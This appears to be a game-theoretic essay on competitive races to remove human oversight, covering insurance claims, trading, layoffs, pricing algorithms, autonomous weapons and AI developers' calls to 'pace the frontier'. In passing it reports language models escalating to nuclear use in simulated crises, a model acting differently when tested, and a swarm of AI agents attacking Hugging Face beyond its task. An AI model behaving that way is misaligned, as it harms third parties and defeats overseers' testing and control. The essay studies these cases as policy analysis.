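In a *Red Queen race*, each competitor's improvement raises the standard the others must meet, so all spend more and none gains on the others. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

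Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues (2008), in *The Red Queen effect*, looked for such races in 11 US industries. They searched almost 77,000 press articles and analyzed more than 4,700 competitive moves, such as price cuts, new products and extra capacity. They also counted how many days rivals took to respond. A company's moves improved its own performance, but they also led rivals to make more moves, and sooner, which lowered the first company's performance. The size of the effect depended on the industry and the company's position in it.

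According to the Smith School's *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, two members of the team drew the lesson that acting is always better than not acting, even if rivals will respond. If that is right, racing is a dominant strategy. The results do not show whether the companies would all have earned more if none of them had moved, which distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a deadlock.

Grimm and Smith think the race makes whole industries fitter. Southwest Airlines put so much pressure on its competitors that most US airlines came to resemble it, and the industry became more efficient, though some airlines went out of business. Barnett and Sorenson (2002), in *The Red Queen in organizational creation and development*, studied thousands of banks that operated in Illinois between 1900 and 1993. They found that this kind of competition made some banks grow faster and also made it harder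 for new banks to enter the market. A Red Queen race can therefore help or harm people outside it.

### Two insurers and the loss of oversight

Suppose two insurance companies each decide whether to let AI settle claims without human review. Automating saves a company 3 million dollars a year. If only one automates, its faster service also wins customers worth 2 million from the other. If both automate, neither wins customers.

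Without human review, nobody at the company notices when the AI makes bad decisions. The company that automated bears part of the cost, for example when the AI pays fraudulent claims. Call this its own loss, a. Both companies bear another part, for example when a scandal at one of them makes people distrust insurers in general. Call this the shared loss, b, and suppose that it is the same whether one company automates or both do. The rest falls on outsiders, such as people whose valid claims the AI rejects. In millions of dollars a year, compared with a market where both companies keep human review, the payoffs are:

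- T = 3 + 2 − a − b
- R = 0
- P = 3 − a − b
- S = −2 − b

| Own loss (a) | Shared loss (b) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | Deadlock |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | Harmony |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −7 | Stag hunt |

The game is a deadlock if the two losses total less than the 3 million saved, and a prisoner's dilemma if they total between 3 and 5 million. If they total more than 5 million, the game is a stag hunt, unless the company's own loss alone exceeds 5 million, which makes it harmony.

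When a is 4 and b is 0, automation costs each company 1 million more than it saves. Each automates anyway, because it would otherwise lose customers worth 2 million. This is a Red Queen race, and both companies would welcome a rule that required human review.

In the stag hunt, a scandal would cost more than a company could gain by automating alone, so each insurer would keep human review if it was at least 80 percent sure that the other would. This result depends on a scandal at one company doing as much harm as scandals at both. If each company that automated did its own 5 million of damage to both, each insurer would do better to keep human review whatever its rival did.

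The example also assumes that the companies keep what they save. If both automate and then compete on price, most of the savings may go to their customers. Suppose that a is 1, b is 0 and each company has to pass on 2.5 million of the 3 million it saves once both have automated. P then falls from 2 to −0.5, and the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The companies are worse off than before they automated, but each company's customers are 2.5 million better off.

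### The speed race in financial markets

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Nobody can approve each trade at that speed, so a firm that wants to compete has to leave the decisions to software.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines two securities that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of one moves, the other follows a moment later, and whoever trades first in between makes a profit. According to Romero's summary in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015), the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds between 2005 and 2011, but they remained equally profitable. Traders were spending more and more to win the same profits. A $300 million cable completed in 2010 cut the time a signal took between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and some firms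 reportedly paid $300,000 a month to use it. Within a few years, microwave towers had made the cable seem obsolete.

A simple example shows why they spend the money. Suppose two trading firms compete for a prize of 10, faster equipment costs 4, and equally fast firms each win half the time. If only one firm buys the equipment, it gets 6 (T) and its rival gets nothing (S). If neither buys it, each gets 5 (R), and if both do, each gets 1 (P). An earlier draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* called the real race "a prisoner's dilemma built directly into the market design".

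A truce between the two firms would not help investors, because investors pay for the prize whether or not the firms race. A firm that offers to trade at a stated price risks having a faster firm accept the offer just after the price becomes outdated. To cover that risk, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices for everybody. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders compete on price instead of speed.

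In the example, this reform would remove the prize and leave each firm with 0, less than the 1 it gets from mutual racing. The firms would therefore like an agreement to spend less on speed but would oppose the reform that protects investors. In the model of Budish and colleagues, competition already eliminates trading firms' net gains, so they would lose little from the reform. Real firms may lose more, because a handful of them win most of the races.

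In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) counted these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, so they obtained every message between traders and the exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, a total of 2.2 billion according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). They identified a race wherever some traders succeeded and others failed in trying to take or cancel the same outdated offer.

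The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about two pounds. Races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won 82 percent of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 percent, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

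They also note that replacing human traders with computers has, on the whole, made trading cheaper. Investors gained from automation but lost part of that gain to the race. The proposed remedy would leave trading to computers and change only the rules under which they compete.

### Layoffs that shrink everybody's sales

Some companies now say they are replacing employees with AI on a large scale. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. Such announcements show what executives expect, or want investors to believe, but not how much the companies gained.

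Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask why companies would keep cutting jobs if laid-off workers stop buying their products. In their model, replacing a worker saves a company s, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The worker then spends less, and the industry's sales fall by ℓ. If N companies share that loss equally, the company that replaced the worker loses only ℓ/N, so it gains s − ℓ/N whatever the other companies do.

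If every task is equally easy to automate, the game depends on how s compares with ℓ/N and ℓ. When s is between ℓ/N and ℓ, every company automates and ends up poorer, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When s is larger than ℓ, every company automates and ends up richer, which is a deadlock.

The paper's illustrative numbers give a deadlock. AI costs 30 percent of a wage, so s is 70 percent of a wage. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent of a wage.

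The result changes when some tasks are harder to automate than others and companies can choose how much to automate. With seven companies and the adjustment costs that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use, each company automates 65 percent of its tasks, although the companies would earn the most if they all stopped at 35 percent. The table compares these choices, with payoffs shown as changes in profit as a percentage of the original wage bill. Racing means automating 65 percent of tasks.

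| What restraint means | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 21.1 | 0 | 1.6 | −19.5 | Deadlock |
| Automating 35 percent | 10.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 | −2.9 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The companies would refuse a ban on automation but welcome a limit. Workers have much more at stake. Their income falls by 45.5 percent if the companies race and by 24.5 percent under the limit that suits the companies best, though lower prices for the industry's products would offset part of the loss.

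Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that companies could agree on a limit by themselves. Each would gain by breaking an agreement, rivals cannot easily see how much a company has automated, and investments in AI are hard to undo. Partial agreements help only a little. If four of the seven companies coordinated, they would automate 50 percent of their tasks, while the other three stayed at 65 percent. A tax on each automated task equal to 30 percent of a wage would bring all seven down to 35 percent.

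More productive AI widens the gap between how much companies automate and how much would be most profitable for all of them. If an automated task yields more output than a human one, each company has an added reason to automate, because it hopes to take customers from its rivals. But they all automate further, so the gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect.

The weakest assumption is that workers spend half of their income on the products of their own industry. Call center workers, for example, spend almost nothing on call centers. If the share were 2 percent instead of 50, ℓ would be 1.4 percent of a wage, and the companies would automate 70 percent of their tasks when about 69 percent would be best for them. The industry would have almost no dilemma, because the drop in spending would hit other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a model with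 one industry understates the total damage, which is plausible, but damage elsewhere gives these companies no reason to hold back.

They also acknowledge that workers may find new and better-paid jobs, as often happened after earlier waves of technology, in which case companies would automate too little. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and they say this would happen only if workers were displaced faster and in larger numbers than they have been so far.

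### Pricing software that pays when rivals have it too

German petrol stations offer a rare chance to compare markets where one, both or neither of two competitors handed pricing to an algorithm. Since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a government agency in real time, and AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

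No public record shows which stations bought the software, so in a 2021 draft Assad and colleagues looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in at least two of three ways within four weeks: how often they changed prices, by how much, and how quickly they reacted to rivals. About 30 percent of stations met this test, mostly from the middle of 2017. Because stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would.

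Stations with no competitor in their postal code earned no more after adopting. Where two stations competed and both adopted, average margins rose by 38 percent and prices by about 4 cents a liter. Where only one adopted, average margins did not change. The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests that the algorithms needed time to learn. By then a station was more likely to respond to its rival's price cut immediately with its own, so undercutting was no longer profitable. The published version of the study found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had adopted.

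Two members of the team, Robert Clark and Daniel Ershov (2023), note that this kind of collusion falls outside most competition laws, which target companies that communicate with each other. They suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts.

If the market averages also hold for each station, T, R and S are all about 0 and P is well above them. That breaks the usual assumption that a player does better when its rival holds back, so the case fits none of the five games. It resembles a stag hunt with the moves reversed, in which joint automation is the stag. A station owner would benefit from buying the software if the competitor across the road had it or was likely to get it. Neither owner would want a treaty against automation, and their gains would come from drivers.

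Laboratory evidence suggests that rivals do not always both delegate. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play firms that competed in pairs for 60 simulated customers. Customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. An algorithm, trained by playing against other algorithms, charged 4 as long as its rival did and dropped its price to 1 after being undercut. One group set prices without the algorithm, another could let it set all their prices, and a third could use its recommendations and override them.

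Between 45 and 86 percent of participants chose the algorithm, depending on the group and the round of the game. More chose it when they could override it, and fewer did as they gained experience. By the last of the five games, prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the group without it, partly because participants undercut the algorithm. A participant who charged 3 against the algorithm's 4 earned 180 instead of 120, but then earned only 30 in the next round, for a two-round total of 210 instead of 240.

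The algorithm in the experiment saved participants no costs, so the experiment left out the main reason to automate in the insurance example. It does show that companies may fail to profit from joint delegation if people keep intervening, which is an advantage of human control for customers.

Delegation to the same supplier can soften competition further. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies large batteries in Australia, which store electricity and sell it when demand is high. Their owners set general goals, and software from another company calculates and submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two-thirds of the capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify.

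Eschenbaum recalculated market prices to test whether a battery could have earned more by offering more power at a lower price. During the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of other owners' batteries on the same software. This happened only when one supplier's software controlled roughly 30 to 70 percent of the battery capacity near the market price. To check whether the software was responsible, Eschenbaum formed 500 comparison groups of similar batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well as the shared software did. The effect cost consumers about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national electricity market but could grow with the number of batteries.

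Software that gives up its owner's profit to protect a competitor is not serving only its owner, as an honest advisor would. Yet all the owners who use it can gain, because it prevents price cuts that they might not manage to avoid by themselves. The same restraint could help rivals out of a harmful race, but here it lets them charge consumers more.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) contains evidence that prices may be lower rather than higher when algorithms set both prices and advertising bids and customers' search costs are high.

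### When outsiders bear the loss

In the insurer example with an own loss of 1 and no shared loss, suppose each company's automation also costs people with valid claims 3 million a year. When both automate, the companies gain 4 million between them and the claimants lose 6 million. Neither company's payoffs include the claimants' loss, so the game between the companies is still a deadlock, even though society as a whole is worse off.

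An honest advisor to either insurer would recommend automating, and could truthfully add that both insurers are better off when both automate than when neither does. The advisor couldn't describe the harm to claimants as the insurer's own problem unless the insurer cares about them or might have to pay for it. Honest advice to every company would therefore lead to full automation, and no company's accounts would show that anything had gone wrong. An advisor to the claimants, or to a government that represents them, would see a loss of 6 million and recommend a rule.

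The same applies to losses that are harder to count, such as courts and regulators no longer understanding how companies reach decisions, or the decline of human influence that the gradual disempowerment thesis predicts. Each company adds a little to these losses but bears almost none of them.

If each insurer had to compensate the claimants, its own loss from automating would rise from 1 to 4 million. T would then be 1, P −1 and S −2, so the deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would still automate, because compensating claimants doesn't remove the gain from taking each other's customers. To make human review the better choice, the charge would have to exceed 4 million, more than the 3 million in compensation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly conclude that their tax has to be higher than the lost spending if AI also helps companies win customers from one another.

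Even the smaller charge would give both insurers a reason to support a law requiring human review, because they would earn more under it. Without the charge, they would have fought any limit on automation.

Better AI could make such a law more expensive. In a paper cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people enough incentive to supervise it well becomes prohibitively expensive. A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. If dropping human review saved each insurer 5 million instead of 3, the charge needed to keep human review in place would rise from 4 to 6 million. More reliable AI would also reject fewer valid claims, so at some point the review might no longer be worth its cost even to the claimants.

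A national rule also leaves companies exposed to foreign competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax on automation in only one country could drive automation abroad. They suggest international coordination or border charges like those used in climate policy. Without either, each government would have a reason to let its companies automate first.

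## Handing military decisions to AI

Armed forces face a deadlier version of the insurers' choice. A weapon that waits for a person's approval reacts more slowly, and a drone that needs its operator stops working when the enemy jams the radio link. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human approval, avoid both problems, but nobody can catch a mistake before they fire. In this game, racing means letting weapons fire without human approval, and restraint means requiring it.

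### Speed against the risk of accidental war

Suppose two hostile states face each other across a border, and a war would cost each of them 100. Four other quantities decide the game:

- v is what a state gains if only its own forces are automated, and what its rival loses, because the faster side wins more battles.
- k is what a state gains from its own automation whatever the rival does, for example from drones that keep working under jamming.
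- q₁ is the risk of accidental war when one side has automated.
- q₂ is that risk when both sides have.

The payoffs, compared with a border where both sides keep human approval, are:

- T = v + k − 100q₁
- R = 0
- P = k − 100q₂
- S = −v − 100q₁

The table sets k at 1.

| Speed advantage (v) | Risk, one automated | Risk, both automated | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −4.2 | Deadlock |
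| 4 | 1% | 3% | 4 | 0 | −2 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 4 | 0 | −9 | −5 | Chicken |
| 4 | 6% | 8% | −1 | 0 | −7 | −10 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 10 | 0 | −9 | −11 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 6% | 8% | 5 | 0 | −7 | −16 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Automating is worth v + k to a state whatever its rival does, because the state either gains the speed advantage or stops the rival from having it. The state has to compare this gain with the danger that automating adds, which is 100q₁ if the rival has kept human approval and 100(q₂ − q₁) if the rival has automated.

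When speed decides battles, v + k is larger than the added danger in both cases, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states automate and neither is faster, so each gains only k, and the risk of war rises.

Chicken arises when the danger comes mainly from two automated forces facing each other. One side's system might mistake a defensive maneuver for an attack and fire, and the other's might fire back within a second, before any officer could ask what happened. An automated force facing human officers is less dangerous because the officers can hesitate. In the chicken row, a state whose rival has already automated would gain 5 by automating too, but doing so would raise the risk of war by 9 percentage points, so it does better to keep human approval.

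The game is a stag hunt when one automated force is already likely to start a war and a second adds little to that risk. Each state then keeps human approval if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will. In the last two rows, a larger speed advantage turns both the chicken game and the stag hunt into prisoner's dilemmas.

In the model, every accident is a full war. If commanders can stop the fighting after the first shots, the loss from an accident is much smaller than 100, and the game becomes more like a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock.

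### Nuclear launch and ordinary combat

A state can automate some military decisions and not others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that, for nuclear weapons, the choice depends mainly on how confident a state is in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A confident state gains almost nothing by answering within seconds. If v and k are both 0 and each automated side adds to the danger, the game is harmony. The United States acted as if it were playing this game in 2022, when it promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, two years before China agreed to anything similar.

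The best-known example of what a human adds comes from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. An officer on watch might still miss its errors, because people who trust a machine too much stop looking for them, a tendency known as automation bias.

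Faster conventional war could also weaken restraint over nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing within hours may decide to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or give local commanders the authority to launch. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have handed over that authority if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. AI that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers would increase this fear by threatening the weapons that a second strike relies on.

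The article also presents the opposing argument that many predictions of disaster assume states will act against their own interests, since leaders want to control escalation themselves and armed forces test their systems and want them to work. This argument is strong if the game is harmony but weak if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where automating is in each state's own interest.

### Wargames with human players

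In the wargame behind *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, much as a driver in chicken might throw away the steering wheel. According to the report, machines are likely to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. The study was exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often unintended escalation would happen.

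*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a more controlled test. In 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of experience in national security played through a simulated crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, giving one an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities and telling the other that those capabilities were unknown. The rival followed a script that escalated in each of three rounds, from a standoff to strikes on early-warning radars.

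In the first round, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and none relied on military force alone. CSIS concludes that AI is not inherently escalatory. But 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the experiment varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. Humans made every decision for the players' side, so the game could not test what happens when two automated forces meet.

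### Wargames with language models

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran 14-day simulations in which one language model played all eight nations. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes, and the researchers scored how far they escalated. All five models tested escalated, even from a neutral starting point, and tended to get into arms races. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback escalated the most.

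*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small open model, to see whether users could prevent the escalation. The average escalation score was 6.37 under the original settings. Making the model's output less random reduced it to 3.33, and asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced it to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes. The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But a state that can make a model less aggressive can also make it more so, and its rival cannot easily see which it has done.

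In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before choosing an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

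The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident pushed an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline, but in every game with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

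Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The models were not playing chicken, because a nuclear strike could win Payne's games outright. In a game of chicken, never conceding would be a serious flaw. With the payoffs in the table, an advisor that never recommends yielding leaves the state it advises 4 points worse off when the rival has already automated.

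The models might also behave differently outside a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that a model's judgment changes when it is being tested. These simulations show that language models can escalate sharply, but they provide little evidence of how often a model advising a real government would do so.

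### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments' conduct gives some evidence of their payoffs. In November 2026 the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

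Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal at the UN talks changed on the last night. By two o'clock, it was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force still undecided. Russia objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that countries agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules.

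The United States had proposed five years of talks on a nonbinding agreement. It argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The Red Cross replies that this law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, and campaigners warn that unpredictable systems could make fatal errors. This dispute is mostly about people a weapon might wrongly kill. Many are not citizens of the state that uses it, so their deaths affect the game only as far as that state cares about them. Even if the American view of the law is right, rules about lawful targets do little to prevent two automated forces from starting a war by accident.

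A state in a deadlock would oppose binding rules, but so might a state in a prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt that did not trust its rivals to comply. Distrust is reasonable here, because a weapon's owner may be able to remove the need for human approval by changing its software after inspectors leave. Russia's refusal even to "negotiate" an instrument that might not be binding looks more like deadlock, though Løvold reports that its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The majority's support is also weak evidence about the military powers' payoffs, since a country that expects to have slower forces gains from a ban that applies to everyone.

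### American and Chinese promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If keeping humans in control was already each side's best choice, both gave up nothing by agreeing to it. The agreement shows that both governments wanted to be seen as cautious, but it doesn't show how much their leaders would rely on AI for warnings and advice.

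Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi extended the idea to other military decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own targets would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

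Bessent added that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition". This fits the idea that the game depends on the size of the decision. Letting a machine start a major operation brings little advantage and great risk, so two rivals can both reject it. However, a machine that shoots down a drone a second sooner is worth having whatever the rival does. The day after Bessent spoke, the Geneva talks ended without the binding rules on weapons that the United States had opposed. As in Aumann's game, though, a promise alone is weak evidence of what either side will do.

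### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's plans are better evidence than its promises, because they cost money and are hard to reverse. On September 30, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. He called the change "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command is due to start by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress. Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

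The plan suggests that the Pentagon puts a high value on v + k, which rules out a state that sees little use in automation. It doesn't show whether the United States would stop if its rivals did, as it would in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. It also doesn't show that machines will decide when to fire, because a force can have thousands of robots and still require a person to approve each attack.

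### Making accidents less likely

States that won't give up autonomous weapons can try to make accidents rarer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about the automated systems they deploy. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

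In chicken, a partial measure of this kind can backfire, just as safety research can. In the chicken row of the table, two states that can't tell who will yield each automate half the time. The overall risk of accidental war is then 3 percent, because a quarter of the time both automate, at a risk of 10 percent, and half the time only one does, at a risk of 1 percent. An agreement that halved the 10 percent to 5 would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would always automate and the risk would rise to 5 percent. To make war less likely than before, the agreement would have to bring the risk between two automated forces below 3 percent.

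## What AI developers' words and actions show about their payoffs

AI companies explain their reasons for racing more openly than armed forces do. In 2026 their leaders described what would make them slow down, and several companies paused training or withheld finished models. Inferring from this which game the companies are in requires knowing how a developer would behave in each.

### How a developer would behave in each game

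| Game | Slows down alone while rivals race | Slows down once rivals have | Supports a binding limit on everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Yes |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | Yes | No | Yes, unless it expects rivals to yield |
| Deadlock | No | No | No |
| Harmony | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that refuses to slow down alone but wants a limit on every company is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. These games differ only in whether the company would also slow down if its rivals did, and companies seldom get the chance to show what they would do.

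A company's praise for restraint is also weaker evidence of its payoffs than actual restraint. In all five games a company does better when its rivals hold back, so even a company with Deadlock payoffs gains if its public appeals persuade a rival to slow down.

### What the leaders have said

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 employee signatures when it appeared on July 28, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for mechanisms to use later, not for anyone to change pace now. The post also quotes Anthropic endorsing the letter as a company.

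The signatories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is a claim about fear (P > S). Their personal comments don't all describe the same game. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that pushing ahead is by default in the interest of individual companies and countries, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That reason fits a stag hunt better, because common knowledge of the danger can lead players in a stag hunt to hold back, while players in a prisoner's dilemma race whatever they know about each other.

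The commenters gave their own views, and a company's payoffs can differ from its employees'. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a post by a supporter of the letter, expresses concern that market competition and the need to pay off debts are driving the two leading companies. An employee who fears a catastrophe may prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, while the employer's investors may prefer the opposite.

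In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Both reasons imply a higher risk of catastrophe, which makes a stag hunt more likely. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

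*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies backed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

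Amodei's stated preferences about a complete halt look like deadlock. He argues that stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI brings great benefits, and developers can build it safely. A worldwide halt would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but someone who believes the other two reasons would still prefer to continue. The companies in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs have similar preferences, since they would refuse a ban on automation but welcome a limit.

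Many signatories of the July letter may feel the same way. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car. Support for pacing is therefore poor evidence that anyone would accept a halt.

### What each company would do alone

| Company | Steps taken or promised alone | Limits wanted for everybody |
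|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company; a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones; a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; common limits on the speed of progress; government power to block training or releases |
| OpenAI | Temporary training pauses after incidents; one model withheld | A voluntary pause coordinated with rivals; proof of safety measures before anyone builds smarter systems |
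| Google DeepMind | None in Hassabis's endorsement | The direction of Amodei's plan, with details still open |
| SpaceX | None in Musk's endorsement | Amodei's plan, without details |

Anthropic distinguished most clearly between steps it would take alone and steps it would take only with others. It admitted outside evaluators unilaterally, but its three-step plan leaves common speed limits to coordination among companies in democracies, and then to agreements with authoritarian governments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days that Anthropic adopted with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for everyone.

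METR found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so a 14-day wait without any AI help would lose Anthropic about a week of progress per model. The actual loss should be smaller, since the rule covers only the new model and staff can keep using older ones. By the same reasoning, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lose at most 30 to 45 days. Over six generations of models, the short wait would shorten Anthropic's lead by at most six weeks, and the long one by at most six to nine months.

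Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With a lead of a few months, Anthropic could therefore stay ahead through the short wait, but it could lose its whole lead during the long one. Its refusal to adopt the long wait on its own fits a fear of being overtaken, in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Either wait would set Anthropic back further if AI came to do a larger share of the research, but never by more than the length of the wait.

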